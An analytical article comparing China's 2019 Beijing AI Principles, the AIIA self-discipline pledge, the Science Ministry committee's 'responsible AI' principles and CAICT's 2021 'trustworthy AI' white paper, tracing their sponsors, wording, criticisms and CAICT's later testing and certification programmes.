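# "Trustworthy AI" and "Responsible AI" in China: CAICT, the Science Ministry's Principles and the Beijing AI Principles

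## The organisations and the order in which they published

Chinese state-linked organisations have described the artificial intelligence (AI) they want mainly as "responsible AI" or "trustworthy AI". Four statements of this kind appeared between May 2019 and July 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, led the release of the Beijing AI Principles. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members are mostly companies, drafted a "joint pledge" on self-discipline. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (the MOST committee) issued principles for "responsible AI". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), then wrote a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the e-commerce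 company JD.com.

All of these bodies are part of the Chinese state or close to it, and the qualities they ask of AI overlap heavily. Yet they describe good AI in different words. The difference may only reflect an accident of translation or a drafter's taste, or it could show which ministry wants to govern AI and with what tools.

### The common background

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes the plan as setting out AI development through 2030 under MOST and other science departments. The plan also called for work on ethics and policy. The AIIA and the MOST committee were both created to carry it out.

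In October 2018 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, told a Politburo study session to watch for the risks of AI and to ensure its "security, reliability, and controllability". CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the speech in its preface. The same three ideas appear in the other texts, so the labels "responsible" and "trustworthy", though they differ, share a political formula. The MOST committee's Principles include the ideas in the opening paragraph, the AIIA's text in an article on how AI systems should operate, and the Beijing AI Principles in a principle on controlling risks.

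The G20 AI Principles of June 2019 came too late to influence the Beijing principles and the draft pledge, which both appeared in May. CAICT, writing two years later, cites the G20 principles as evidence that trustworthy AI "is becoming a global consensus". It may therefore have chosen the word "trustworthy" partly because of its use abroad.

### The bodies and their sponsors

BAAI is primarily a Beijing city institution. A Beijing Daily article on the municipal government's website credits the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and Haidian District with launching it in November 2018. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy*, a Peking University news item, puts the institute under the "direction and support" of the city and district governments, and mentions that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, attended the founding. ChinAI's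 *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, lists his ministry, MOST, as a supporter, alongside Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii. The South China Morning Post also names the municipality and the ministry as backers. None of these accounts gives the sums, so the split of costs between city, ministry and companies remains unclear. BAAI conducts and funds research but has no regulatory role. In 2019 it was planning to support 300 AI scholars with about $71,000 a year.

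The MOST committee has seven members. New America's *Translation* (2019) of its principles lists five academics, including the chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and two people from companies, Zhou Bowen of JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition firm Megvii. China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) mentions only experts from universities and research institutions. Xue described the committee's job as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. That job includes no power to fine, license or inspect anyone. Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) dates the committee's founding to February 2019, while New America, relying on Xue, dates it to March. According to the preface to the Chinese text of the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the office that promotes the 2017 plan created the committee.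 This fits the usual description of it as a MOST body, since MOST leads the plan.

CAICT is closer to the practical work of regulation. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, describes it as subordinate to MIIT and as often representing the ministry's position. It does not make law, but it tests products, and in April 2021 it opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme to which companies can submit their systems. A company may therefore encounter CAICT's terms in a test result, which neither BAAI nor the MOST committee offered.

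The AIIA's ministerial affiliation is less clear. According to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the joint pledge, a group of institutions led by CAICT launched it in October 2017, which would make it MIIT's alliance. Luong and Arnold write that the economic planning agency, MOST, MIIT and the internet regulator together led the founding institutions, including CAICT. The accounts could both be true if CAICT did the organising and the four central bodies lent their authority. Li Meng, a vice minister at MOST, promised the alliance his ministry's strong support in 2017. In daily practice, however, the alliance seems closer to MIIT. Those attending its February 2026 plenary included a serving MIIT official, CAICT's president, and a former MIIT vice minister who chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary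 Meeting in 2026* (2026).

Luong and Arnold counted 567 members in the alliance, 511 of them companies, but state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chairs. The alliance also runs competitions whose winners receive public money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI contest received 500,000 yuan in cash and 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years. The alliance's pledges are voluntary, but small companies have reasons to stay on good terms with it.

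A second alliance, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA), endorsed the Beijing principles on the day of their release. A tie between AITISA and MOST, like the AIIA's to MIIT, is plausible but unproven. The one hint is that the 2017 plan, which MOST leads, called on companies and research bodies to set up an "AI Industry and Technology Innovation Alliance", which is almost AITISA's name. But a similar name does not establish who supervises the alliance, and Luong and Arnold present the AIIA, too, as an instrument of that plan. MOST also helped to sponsor the AIIA, so that alliance, at least, was not linked to MIIT alone.

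### Four texts in twenty-six months

| Date | Text | Published by | Main state sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI, with universities, institutes and AITISA | City of Beijing, with support from MOST |
| 31 May 2019 | Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline (draft) | AIIA | MIIT, through CAICT; three other central bodies at the founding |
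| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence | MOST committee | MOST |
| July 2021 | White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence | CAICT and JD Explore Academy | MIIT |

The Beijing principles are better dated to 25 May than to 28 May, the date given by New America and some other sources. The official English page of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* gives 25 May, and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published on Sunday 26 May, reports that they were unveiled on Saturday. The later date probably comes from republication. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May at its head but gives 25 May in its text.

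The three texts of 2019 appeared too close together to be read as replies to one another. Barely three weeks separate the first from the last, and the science minister said in May that the MOST committee was already drafting its text. CAICT, by contrast, had two years of Chinese and foreign principles to look back on when it wrote its white paper, which it released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai (He, 2021, *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*).

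None of the four is binding law. The Beijing AI Principles are offered as "an initiative". The AIIA's pledge would commit only those who signed it, and in June 2019 it was still a draft, open for comment until the end of the month. CAICT's paper is a study with recommendations, and its preface invites criticism and correction.

The MOST committee's principles come nearest to official policy. Neither the Beijing text nor the draft pledge came from a body that a ministry had appointed to write national principles. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records the committee's eight principles as enacted by the central government but calls them "aspirational". They include no penalties and name no enforcement body. They do have political standing. At BAAI's conference in October 2019, Li Meng cited them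 as a statement of China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

### The same people in several rooms

The membership lists do not differ much, which suggests that the different words did not come from separate circles of experts. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter of the Beijing principles and also sat on the MOST committee, as he states on BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* page. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, the dean of BAAI, sat on the committee too. Xinhua calls Zeng "BAAI director", but this can hardly mean that he ran the institute, since Deng names Huang as first dean in November 2018 and ChinAI still has Huang in that post at the conference a year later. *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, which Huang later wrote with two colleagues (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), reviewed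 the ethical principles that Chinese government bodies, institutes and companies had published, including those of the two bodies Huang served.

At least two people belonged to both the Beijing and MOST groups, so the differences between the two texts cannot be due to the groups' ignorance of each other's work.

JD.com links CAICT to the other organisations. JD.com's Zhou Bowen sat on the MOST committee, the company had a joint laboratory with BAAI, and its cloud and AI business belonged to the AIIA. JD.com and other partners had also written a guide to European privacy law with CAICT before the white paper. CAICT published the guide on 29 May 2019, between the Beijing principles and the draft pledge (Tai and Webster, 2019, *DigiChina Digest*).

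Zhou's own part in the white paper is less certain than his company's. The author's note to his World Economic Forum essay, *三大举措,迎接智能经济新时代*, lists him as a vice president of JD.com, president of its cloud and AI business and head of a "Technology Exploration Lab". The lab's name is similar to "JD Explore Academy", but they may not be the same unit. Zhou did co-write a technical review on the subject, called *Trustworthy AI*, but that does not establish that he wrote the white paper.

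Named individuals connect BAAI to the MOST committee, while the known connection between either of them and CAICT's paper is a corporate partner. The split between "responsible" and "trustworthy" is therefore easier to understand as a difference between institutions and their tasks than as a disagreement between schools of thought.

### The Chinese words

English translations create some differences that are absent in Chinese. The worst case is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". It forms half of 安全可控, "secure/safe and controllable", a stock phrase of Chinese technology policy that heads an article in the AIIA's pledge and a principle in the MOST text. New America's translators write "safe/secure". The English version of the MOST principles from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), has "safety, reliability and controllability", while the English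 translation of CAICT's preface, quoting Xi, has "security, reliability, and controllability". This difference in translation is not evidence that the scientists worry about accidents and the industry ministry about attackers. The English text of the Beijing principles uses both words, referring to the security of data, the safety and security of the AI system itself, and the safety of its surroundings.

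"Responsible" is 负责任 (*fu zeren*), literally "bearing responsibility". The phrase 负责任的人工智能, "responsible AI", is slightly odd grammatically because duties ordinarily fall on people and organisations. The MOST committee resolves this in its sixth principle by assigning responsibility to developers, users and others concerned. "Trustworthy" is 可信 (*kexin*), literally "can be believed", which applies naturally to a product. A face-recognition system can be tested to see whether it is 可信, so the term suits an organisation that does such testing.

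The MOST committee also asked for trustworthiness in 2019, but it used the word 可信赖 (*kexinlai*), "can be trusted and relied on", where CAICT uses the shorter 可信. The two words probably don't represent rival concepts, because the committee's ethical norms of September 2021, *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, used 可信 instead, in the pair 可控可信, "controllable and trustworthy".

The labels also overlapped in 2019. The preamble to the AIIA's pledge calls for development that is both "trustworthy" and "responsible", and the Beijing AI Principles include a principle named "Be Responsible" alongside a demand that ethical design make systems trustworthy. The word's position in a document is more informative than its spelling. The MOST committee lists 可信赖 last among four qualities that AI systems should gradually acquire, after being open to audit, supervision and tracing. CAICT named its whole framework after the same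 idea.

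## What the 2019 principles mean by responsible AI

The MOST committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) put "responsible AI" in the subtitle of its principles but never defined it, and none of the eight principles contains the phrase. In the Chinese text, 负责任 ("responsible") appears in the title and in the official preface, which presents responsible AI as the document's theme, but not in the principles themselves. The committee's meaning has to be inferred from what the principles require and of whom.

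### The eight principles of the MOST committee

The committee addresses its opening paragraph to the "various parties related to AI development", which could include almost anyone. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019), a China Daily report, describes the principles a little more precisely as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. Their grammar gives some further indication of who is meant. In both the Chinese and New America's translation, the first five say what "AI development", "AI" or "AI systems" should do, and only the sixth begins with people. The last two begin without a subject, though their content points mostly to governments.

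The first principle, harmony and friendliness, makes the common well-being of humanity the aim of AI development. AI should conform to human values and promote "human-machine harmony", on the premise of "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights". MERICS, a German think tank on China, warns in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) against reading liberal democratic values into "human rights" here. It takes "societal security" to mean stability, with collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, placed ahead of individual freedom. The Chinese wording gives this reading some support. The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence wrote 人类权益, "the rights and interests of human beings", rather than 人权, the ordinary term for human rights. It used 权益 again in the second principle, where the translators do write "rights and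 interests". However, the committee's official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also uses the stronger phrase "human rights" in the first principle.

The second principle, fairness and justice, calls for equal opportunity and for an end to bias and discrimination at every step from data acquisition to application. It relies on better technology and management, so the duty falls mainly on developers and companies. The official English version softens the requirement by adding "as much as possible", which is not in the Chinese.

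The third principle, inclusivity and sharing, is closer to economic policy, and an engineering team can do little about most of it. AI should save resources, help every industry upgrade, narrow the gaps between regions, help disadvantaged groups adapt, and avoid "data and platform monopolies". The fourth, respect for privacy, is much more concrete. It requires limits and standards for collecting, storing, processing and using personal information, and better ways for people to withdraw their authorisation.

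Trustworthiness appears only in the fifth principle, "secure/safe and controllable". In New America's translation, AI systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness". In the official English version, the improvements are meant to make systems "more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor", which merges the two stages and makes trustworthiness a matter of degree. The Chinese 逐步实现, "gradually achieve", supports New America's translation. The principle also calls for robustness and for the ability to assess and manage AI security, an ability only an institution could have.

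The sixth principle, shared responsibility, comes closest to explaining the subtitle. Developers, users and other parties should have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and should obey laws, ethical rules and standards. An "accountability mechanism" should settle who is responsible for what. The committee includes 受用者, people on the receiving end of AI, whom New America calls "beneficiaries", among the responsible parties, but doesn't explain what they might have to answer for. The principle also protects people's right to know about possible risks and impacts, and opposes using AI for illegal activities.

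The seventh principle, open collaboration, supports cooperation across disciplines and borders and an international governance framework with broad consensus. The eighth is agile governance, under which rules should respect the "natural laws" of AI development, deal with risks promptly, and cover the whole life cycle of products and services. It also calls for research on the risks of more advanced AI.

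### The fifteen Beijing principles

The drafters of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* sorted their principles by activity, which makes it easier to tell who should do what.

Seven principles concern research and development. Under "Do Good" and "For Humanity", AI should benefit mankind and the environment, and its makers should respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. "Be Responsible" requires researchers and developers to consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and to "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them". "Control Risks" is about robustness, reliability and controllability. "Be Ethical" calls for designing systems to be trustworthy, for example by reducing bias and increasing transparency, predictability and traceability. "Be Diverse and Inclusive" calls for AI to benefit people its applications might otherwise neglect, and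 "Open and Share" encourages open platforms to counter monopolies.

Three principles concern use. Under "Use Wisely and Properly", users should know enough about a system to operate it as designed and avoid misuse. "Informed-consent" covers a system's effects on people's rights and interests, and includes a way to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens. "Education and Training" is meant to help people adapt to AI psychologically and emotionally as well as technically.

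The remaining five principles are about governance. "Optimizing Employment" covers jobs, and "Harmony and Cooperation" covers joint work across disciplines, organisations and regions. "Adaptation and Moderation" calls for rules that keep pace with AI without hindering its proper use. "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for more detailed guidelines in particular fields, and "Long-term Planning" calls for research on the risks of future systems.

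| Subject | MOST committee's principles | Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Common well-being of humanity; human-machine harmony | Benefit to mankind and the environment; dignity, freedom, autonomy |
| Fairness | Eliminate bias and discrimination at every step | Make systems "as fair as possible"; reduce bias |
| Privacy | A principle of its own, with limits at each stage of data handling | A clause in "For Humanity"; data revocation in unexpected cases |
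| Control | Reliable, controllable systems; capacity for security assessment | Robust, controllable systems; safe data and surroundings |
| Responsibility | Developers, users and others; an accountability mechanism | Researchers and developers must act on risks; users must be competent |
| Employment | Not mentioned | Caution over applications with "huge impacts" on jobs |
| International cooperation | A framework with broad consensus that respects national practices | A global governance "ecosystem"; no "malicious AI race" |
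| Long-term risk | Research on "increasingly advanced AI" | Research on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence |

### Where the two texts differ

Much of what the two texts share is common to AI principles everywhere. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) report, in the English version of their review, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, that BAAI researchers compared more than 20 sets of AI principles, in which privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness recurred. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, finds that the Chinese texts of 2019, including the AIIA's draft pledge, add two subjects of their own, inclusivity and open sharing.

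The two documents differ most clearly on employment, which only the Beijing text mentions. It calls for an "inclusive" attitude to AI's effect on jobs in general but caution in promoting applications that could affect very many of them. The MOST committee addresses the subject only indirectly, through its support for disadvantaged groups and industrial upgrading. The committee goes further on inequality between regions, which it wants to narrow, while the Beijing text calls for "equal development opportunities". It is also far more detailed on privacy. The Beijing text gives people more say over a system's wider effects, since it asks for informed consent and the committee asks only for notice.

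Both documents favour international cooperation. The Beijing AI Principles include the aim of preventing a "malicious AI race". The Science Ministry's Principles call for "full respect for each country's principles and practices", a condition that would also shield China's own rules from outside pressure. A ministry's committee has more reason to insist on that condition than a research institute does, though no drafting record confirms that this was its motive.

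On long-term risk, the two texts differ more in wording than in substance. Both call for continuing research and end with the hope that AI will always be beneficial. The Beijing text names artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like ability) and superintelligence (AI far beyond it), and the technology news site TechNode gave it credit for this in 2019. The committee wrote only of "increasingly advanced AI". Zeng Yi worked on both texts, so the vaguer phrase probably reflects official caution more than a lack of interest.

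Commentators often single out harmony as the Chinese element of the principles. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, calls its application to ethics unique to China. The phrase "human-machine harmony" appears only in the MOST text. The Beijing text uses harmony to mean cooperation in governance and also includes a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", which Zhu takes to mean symbiosis between humans and AI. MERICS suggests that human-machine harmony, read together with the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may be a way to prepare society for more data-driven monitoring.

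Zeng himself gives a quite different explanation in an interview that Zhu quotes. He finds purely human-centred principles short-sighted, because they neglect nature and because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026), a study of Chinese philosophy and AI ethics, supports the philosophical reading. In the Confucian tradition, harmony means balancing differences and is the opposite of conformity. This makes the MERICS reading a less natural account of the word, but officials could still use it that way, and the committee's single phrase is too short to settle the question.

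The vocabulary has also met resistance abroad. As Zhu recounts, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African representatives approved, but others could not accept "harmony" or "a community with a shared future for mankind". The latter is a Chinese diplomatic phrase that both 2019 texts use in their opening paragraphs. The final recommendation instead uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

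### Duties of people and properties of systems

The Chinese words suggest that "responsible" describes people and "trustworthy" describes systems. Both texts mostly follow this distinction, assigning duties to people and making trustworthiness a goal for systems.

The committee's subtitle applies "responsible" to AI itself. Since the subtitle covers all eight principles, responsible AI must include the trustworthy systems in the fifth. Trustworthiness is then a part of responsible AI rather than an alternative to it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, also treats it as a part. The review found researchers using "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI", and it defines responsible AI by six qualities, one of which is "trustworthy".

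The Beijing text also doesn't clearly separate the properties of systems from the responsibilities of people. "Be Ethical" includes making the system "more traceable, auditable and accountable". Engineers can make a system traceable and auditable, but a system can't apologise, pay damages or be dismissed. "Accountable" makes sense here only if it means that the system leaves evidence others can use to hold people to account. Wu and colleagues describe a technique for this, called provenance, in which engineers record where the training data, the model and each decision came from, so that an auditor can follow the record back after an accident. Yet Wu and colleagues also write of auditors investigating "the responsibility of AI systems", so even Huang, who was on the MOST committee, did not distinguish the two ideas.

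Some scholars would reject this mixture. The 2022 essay *Responsible Artificial Intelligence: From Principles to Practice* places responsibility with people and organisations. It argues that calling a machine responsible would excuse them, although using AI demands more responsibility from them. It also denies that the AI artefact needs to be "ethical, trustworthy, or responsible", because guidelines should address the whole social and technical setting. This view fits the committee's sixth principle well but its fifth badly. It also seems too strict, because a good test result gives a buyer some reason to trust a system, even if nobody knows how well the company behind it behaves.

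*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that responsibility takes more than behaving in a certain way, and that humans meet its conditions but current AI systems do not. Tests of behaviour therefore cannot show that a system is responsible. This is an objection to the phrase "responsible AI" taken literally, but not to a text that assigns the responsibility to developers and users, as the committee's does. Because the claim covers only current systems, it is compatible with Zeng's thought that a future AI might be a moral agent. If that happened, the division between responsible people and trustworthy systems would need revision.

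Of the two labels, "trustworthy" is arguably more about technology. The 2021 survey *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* says the term focuses on the principles of the technology itself, but notes "huge overlaps" with responsible AI. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, a study of articles on WeChat and other sites, found that writers often cited both the European Union's guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and Microsoft's principles for "Responsible AI". The EU guidelines came out in April 2019, two months before the committee's text, so the committee could have adopted "trustworthy". Its reasons for choosing "responsible" are not on record, but the word suits its emphasis on self-discipline and shared duties.

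### The criticism that the principles lack force

Critics noticed the lack of enforcement at once. TechNode complained in 2019 that the Beijing principles, though more substantial than the OECD's, lacked concrete steps for implementation. Zhu reports a wider suspicion of "ethics washing", the practice of issuing non-binding guidelines to escape regulation. MERICS sees a large gap between principle and practice in many countries, especially in China. One of its examples is Megvii, whose co-founder Yin Qi was a member of the MOST committee. Megvii was among the few Chinese companies to set up an internal AI ethics committee, but one of the foreigners listed on it said that he had never joined.

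In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), Fung and Etienne compare the committee's principles with the EU's. They distrust the apparent worldwide agreement on AI ethics, and contrast a Chinese text that mainly promotes good outcomes with a European one that sets firmer prohibitions. The difference is one of degree, since the committee does prohibit "abuse and malicious application" of AI, but it doesn't say what counts as abuse, and it uses "promote" far more often than "prohibit".

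Defenders can reply that both texts were written as a beginning. The Beijing drafters devoted one principle to "more specific and detailed guidelines". The MOST committee called for an accountability mechanism and for its principles to be applied throughout a product's life cycle. The same committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) also signed the ethical norms of 2021, whose stated purposes include implementing the 2019 principles in detail. This answers the charge that the drafters mistook principles for rules, but it doesn't show that anyone's conduct changed in the meantime. Neither 2019 text set a deadline for the rules or specified who should write them.

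Wu and colleagues argue that ethical principles have to become software specifications, which engineers then check at each stage from data collection to the running system. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans could try to follow the committee's second principle by eliminating discrimination. It could withhold sex and ethnicity from the model, require equal approval rates for different groups, require similar decisions for similar applicants, or check whether sex or ethnicity had a causal influence on the outcome. Wu and colleagues list all four as definitions of fairness that researchers use, and note that some are incompatible with one another. The principle does not specify which one to use, so a bank could satisfy one definition, fail another and still claim to comply.

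TechNode's other criticism is that the principles are hard to take seriously when the Chinese state uses AI to watch its citizens and profile ethnic minorities. Neither text exempts the police, who are "users" of AI when they run face recognition. But the committee makes "societal security" a premise of its first principle, and MERICS argues that the leadership sees no contradiction between AI ethics and surveillance because it ranks security and stability above privacy and individual rights. By that ranking, the police could call their system responsible, and a more exact definition of fairness or privacy would not stop them unless it also bound the state.

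## What CAICT means by trustworthy AI

CAICT wrote its 2021 white paper for an industry that builds and sells AI. It uses "trustworthiness" to mean the degree to which people can rely on an AI system, product or service to be secure, reliable, explainable and accountable, among other things. Trustworthy AI is the technical and managerial work that gives a system these qualities. CAICT credits the computer scientist He Jifeng with introducing the term in China in 2017. The term was therefore used in China before the EU and the G20 adopted it, even if their example later made it more attractive.

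CAICT places the work of making AI trustworthy between ethics and law. Ethics gives high-level guidance and law constrains results, but an engineer can't learn much from either about what to build. CAICT wants to turn both into requirements for engineers and managers. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans would have to compare approval rates for different groups before releasing its model, and someone would have to sign off on the result.

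The division is slightly oversimplified, because law regulates process as well as results. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 already limited the collection of personal data to what is lawful, legitimate and necessary, and the AIIA's pledge uses the same three conditions. CAICT also recommended more legislation on trustworthy AI, so it was not offering testing as a substitute for law.

A year later CAICT widened the concept in its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (*人工智能白皮书（2022 年）*), which calls trustworthy AI a "bridge" between AI governance and industrial practice. According to CAICT, the term once described only the state of a technology, product or service, but had come to mean a method that also covers a company's management, research and operations. "Trustworthy" can therefore refer to a product that has passed its tests or to a company that follows certain procedures. The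 two claims need different evidence, because a company with good procedures can still release a bad model.

### Where the five characteristics come from

The white paper draws its five characteristics mainly from two sources, the more important of which is the AIIA's joint pledge. CAICT led the alliance's founding and serves as its secretariat, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. In the draft of 31 May 2019 that New America translated, the pledge's second chapter consists of Articles 5 to 9, which match the five characteristics almost one for one.

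The heading of Article 5 changed from "secure/safe [安全] and controllable" to "reliable and controllable". The AIIA asked companies to assess a system's risks throughout its life, make it robust and hard to tamper with, and ensure that humans could promptly take it over. CAICT's definition of trustworthiness still includes security.

Article 6, "transparent and explainable", kept its name. Under it, companies should be able to describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decisions. Article 7, on privacy, became "data protection". It calls for stronger protection of minors and for technical measures against leaks.

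Article 8 became "clear responsibilities". Under this article, companies should define rights and obligations at each stage, from research to operation, so that the responsible party can be found quickly after an accident. The article also encourages new forms of insurance to spread the risk. CAICT kept this idea in 2021, when it recommended commercial AI insurance.

Article 9, "diversity and inclusivity", became "diversity and tolerance". The change in wording probably comes from translation, as MacroPolo renders CAICT's phrase as "diversity and inclusiveness". The article calls for varied research teams and comprehensive training data. It also tells companies to keep testing their algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion.

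The white paper's second source is a 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues that counted how often principles appear in 84 AI ethics documents from around the world. CAICT's characteristics correspond to the five most frequent principles.

| Joint pledge, draft of May 2019 | CAICT's characteristic, 2021 | Closest principle in the count | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, transparent and explainable | Transparent and explainable | Transparency | 73 |
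| Article 9, diversity and inclusivity | Diversity and tolerance | Fairness | 68 |
| Article 5, secure/safe and controllable | Reliable and controllable | Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Article 8, clarify responsibilities | Clear responsibilities | Responsibility | 60 |
| Article 7, protect privacy | Data protection | Privacy | 47 |
| Article 2, enhance well-being | None | Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
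| Article 1, human-oriented | None | Autonomy | 34 |

The list can hardly have come from Jobin and colleagues' count, which was published in September 2019, more than three months after the AIIA released its draft with the same five headings. Matt Sheehan noticed in MacroPolo that the five characteristics almost exactly match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte, but that framework dates from 2020, so it cannot be the source either. Deloitte and the AIIA probably drew on the same international principles.

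Keeping only the five most common principles left out beneficence, which both the MOST committee and the Beijing drafters had put first. Beneficence appeared in 41 of the 84 documents, one short of half. Frequency is also a weak reason for leaving a principle out, since drafters may mention privacy more often than human welfare because privacy is easier to write a rule about.

The white paper's reference list includes AIIA documents but neither set of 2019 principles. This is weak evidence about CAICT's motives, because its reference lists are a poor guide to what it had read or valued. In its 2022 paper, for example, CAICT discusses the AIIA's pledge in the text but leaves it out of the reference list.

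The pledge covers more than the five characteristics. Its first chapter commits companies to human freedom and dignity, well-being, fairness and the avoidance of harm, none of which became a separate characteristic. Fairness reappears under diversity, but in a narrower form. Article 3 warns against "placing disadvantaged people in an even more unfavorable position", while Article 9 is mostly about whether an algorithm discriminates. An algorithm could treat every group alike and still make life harder for people who were already badly off. The characteristics also cover the avoidance of harm only in part. Article 4 includes harm from the abuse of AI, which can happen even when a system is reliable and controllable.

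Article 11 partly explains this. It calls for companies to make ethical principles measurable and to build the capacity to assess them. Its examples are security and controllability, transparency and explainability, privacy, and diversity and inclusiveness, which are four of the five later characteristics. None comes from the first chapter. The AIIA seems to have already separated the values it hoped to measure from those it could only affirm. But CAICT also kept clear responsibility, which is not among the examples, so ease of measurement cannot be the whole explanation.

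### From terms to tests

CAICT describes the risks of AI mainly as defects. A report by He on the white paper's release lists insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions among them. A tester can look for a defect if someone has first defined it precisely enough.

Robustness is the easiest property to test. A tester changes the input slightly, in ways that should not matter, and counts how often the output changes. For a system that reads road signs, this could mean adding stickers to the signs or altering the light. The system is robust to these changes if it still recognises the signs, but the result applies only to the changes the tester thought of trying.

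Transparency breaks down into several smaller tests. For reproducibility, the tester runs the system again with the same data and settings and checks that the result is the same. For traceability, the tester picks a past decision and checks its provenance records. A company could pass both tests even if its own engineers don't understand why the model made its decisions.

For data protection, CAICT recommends techniques such as federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. In the basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This gives privacy an exact measure, but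 the definition doesn't determine how small ε should be. A company can therefore choose a large ε and truthfully advertise differential privacy while providing very little privacy.

Fairness is even harder to test, because the tester has to choose between competing definitions as well as set a threshold. Testing the system reveals almost nothing about responsibility. An assessor can check that contracts name a responsible party and that the company keeps logs, but whether that party pays after an accident depends on courts and insurers.

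These tests suit a system with a known task. For artificial general intelligence, which has no single task, CAICT asks in the white paper for early research on how to make it trustworthy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that published the English translation, summarises this as "a cautious approach" to research on general AI. CAICT asked for early work on trustworthiness, though the summary could give the impression that it wanted research on general AI to slow down.

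### What the certificates are worth

Testing began before the white paper. In 2020 the AIIA issued a guide to putting trustworthy AI into operation and published its first assessments, which covered 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. CAICT called the results an important reference for customers choosing a product, and opened its own evaluation programme in April 2021, three months before the paper appeared. The paper gave a theory to work already under way, which may be why the characteristics it describes are so well suited to testing.

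The first certificates for facial recognition followed in November 2021. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, wrote that the certificates could speed up progress on making algorithms interpretable if the tests were rigorous. Otherwise they could become "a form of bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an official body uses its position to collect money or influence without providing much in return. A few months earlier he had expected the tests to be crude at first and to improve with time.

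The certificates remain voluntary. The OECD's database of AI policies lists MIIT as the organisation responsible for the *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* but classes the paper as non-binding. Companies that seek a certificate presumably want to impress customers or officials.

The testing has grown a great deal since then. CAICT's 2025 report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, describes a safety benchmark for large models that CAICT built with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities. It contains over a million test items and more than 80 attack templates. A separate set of over 15,000 items tests models that write code, in nine programming languages and with 13 attack methods.

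The results suggest that CAICT does not simply pass everyone. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. CAICT would have little reason to publish such findings about the country's best-known models if it were interested only in selling certificates.

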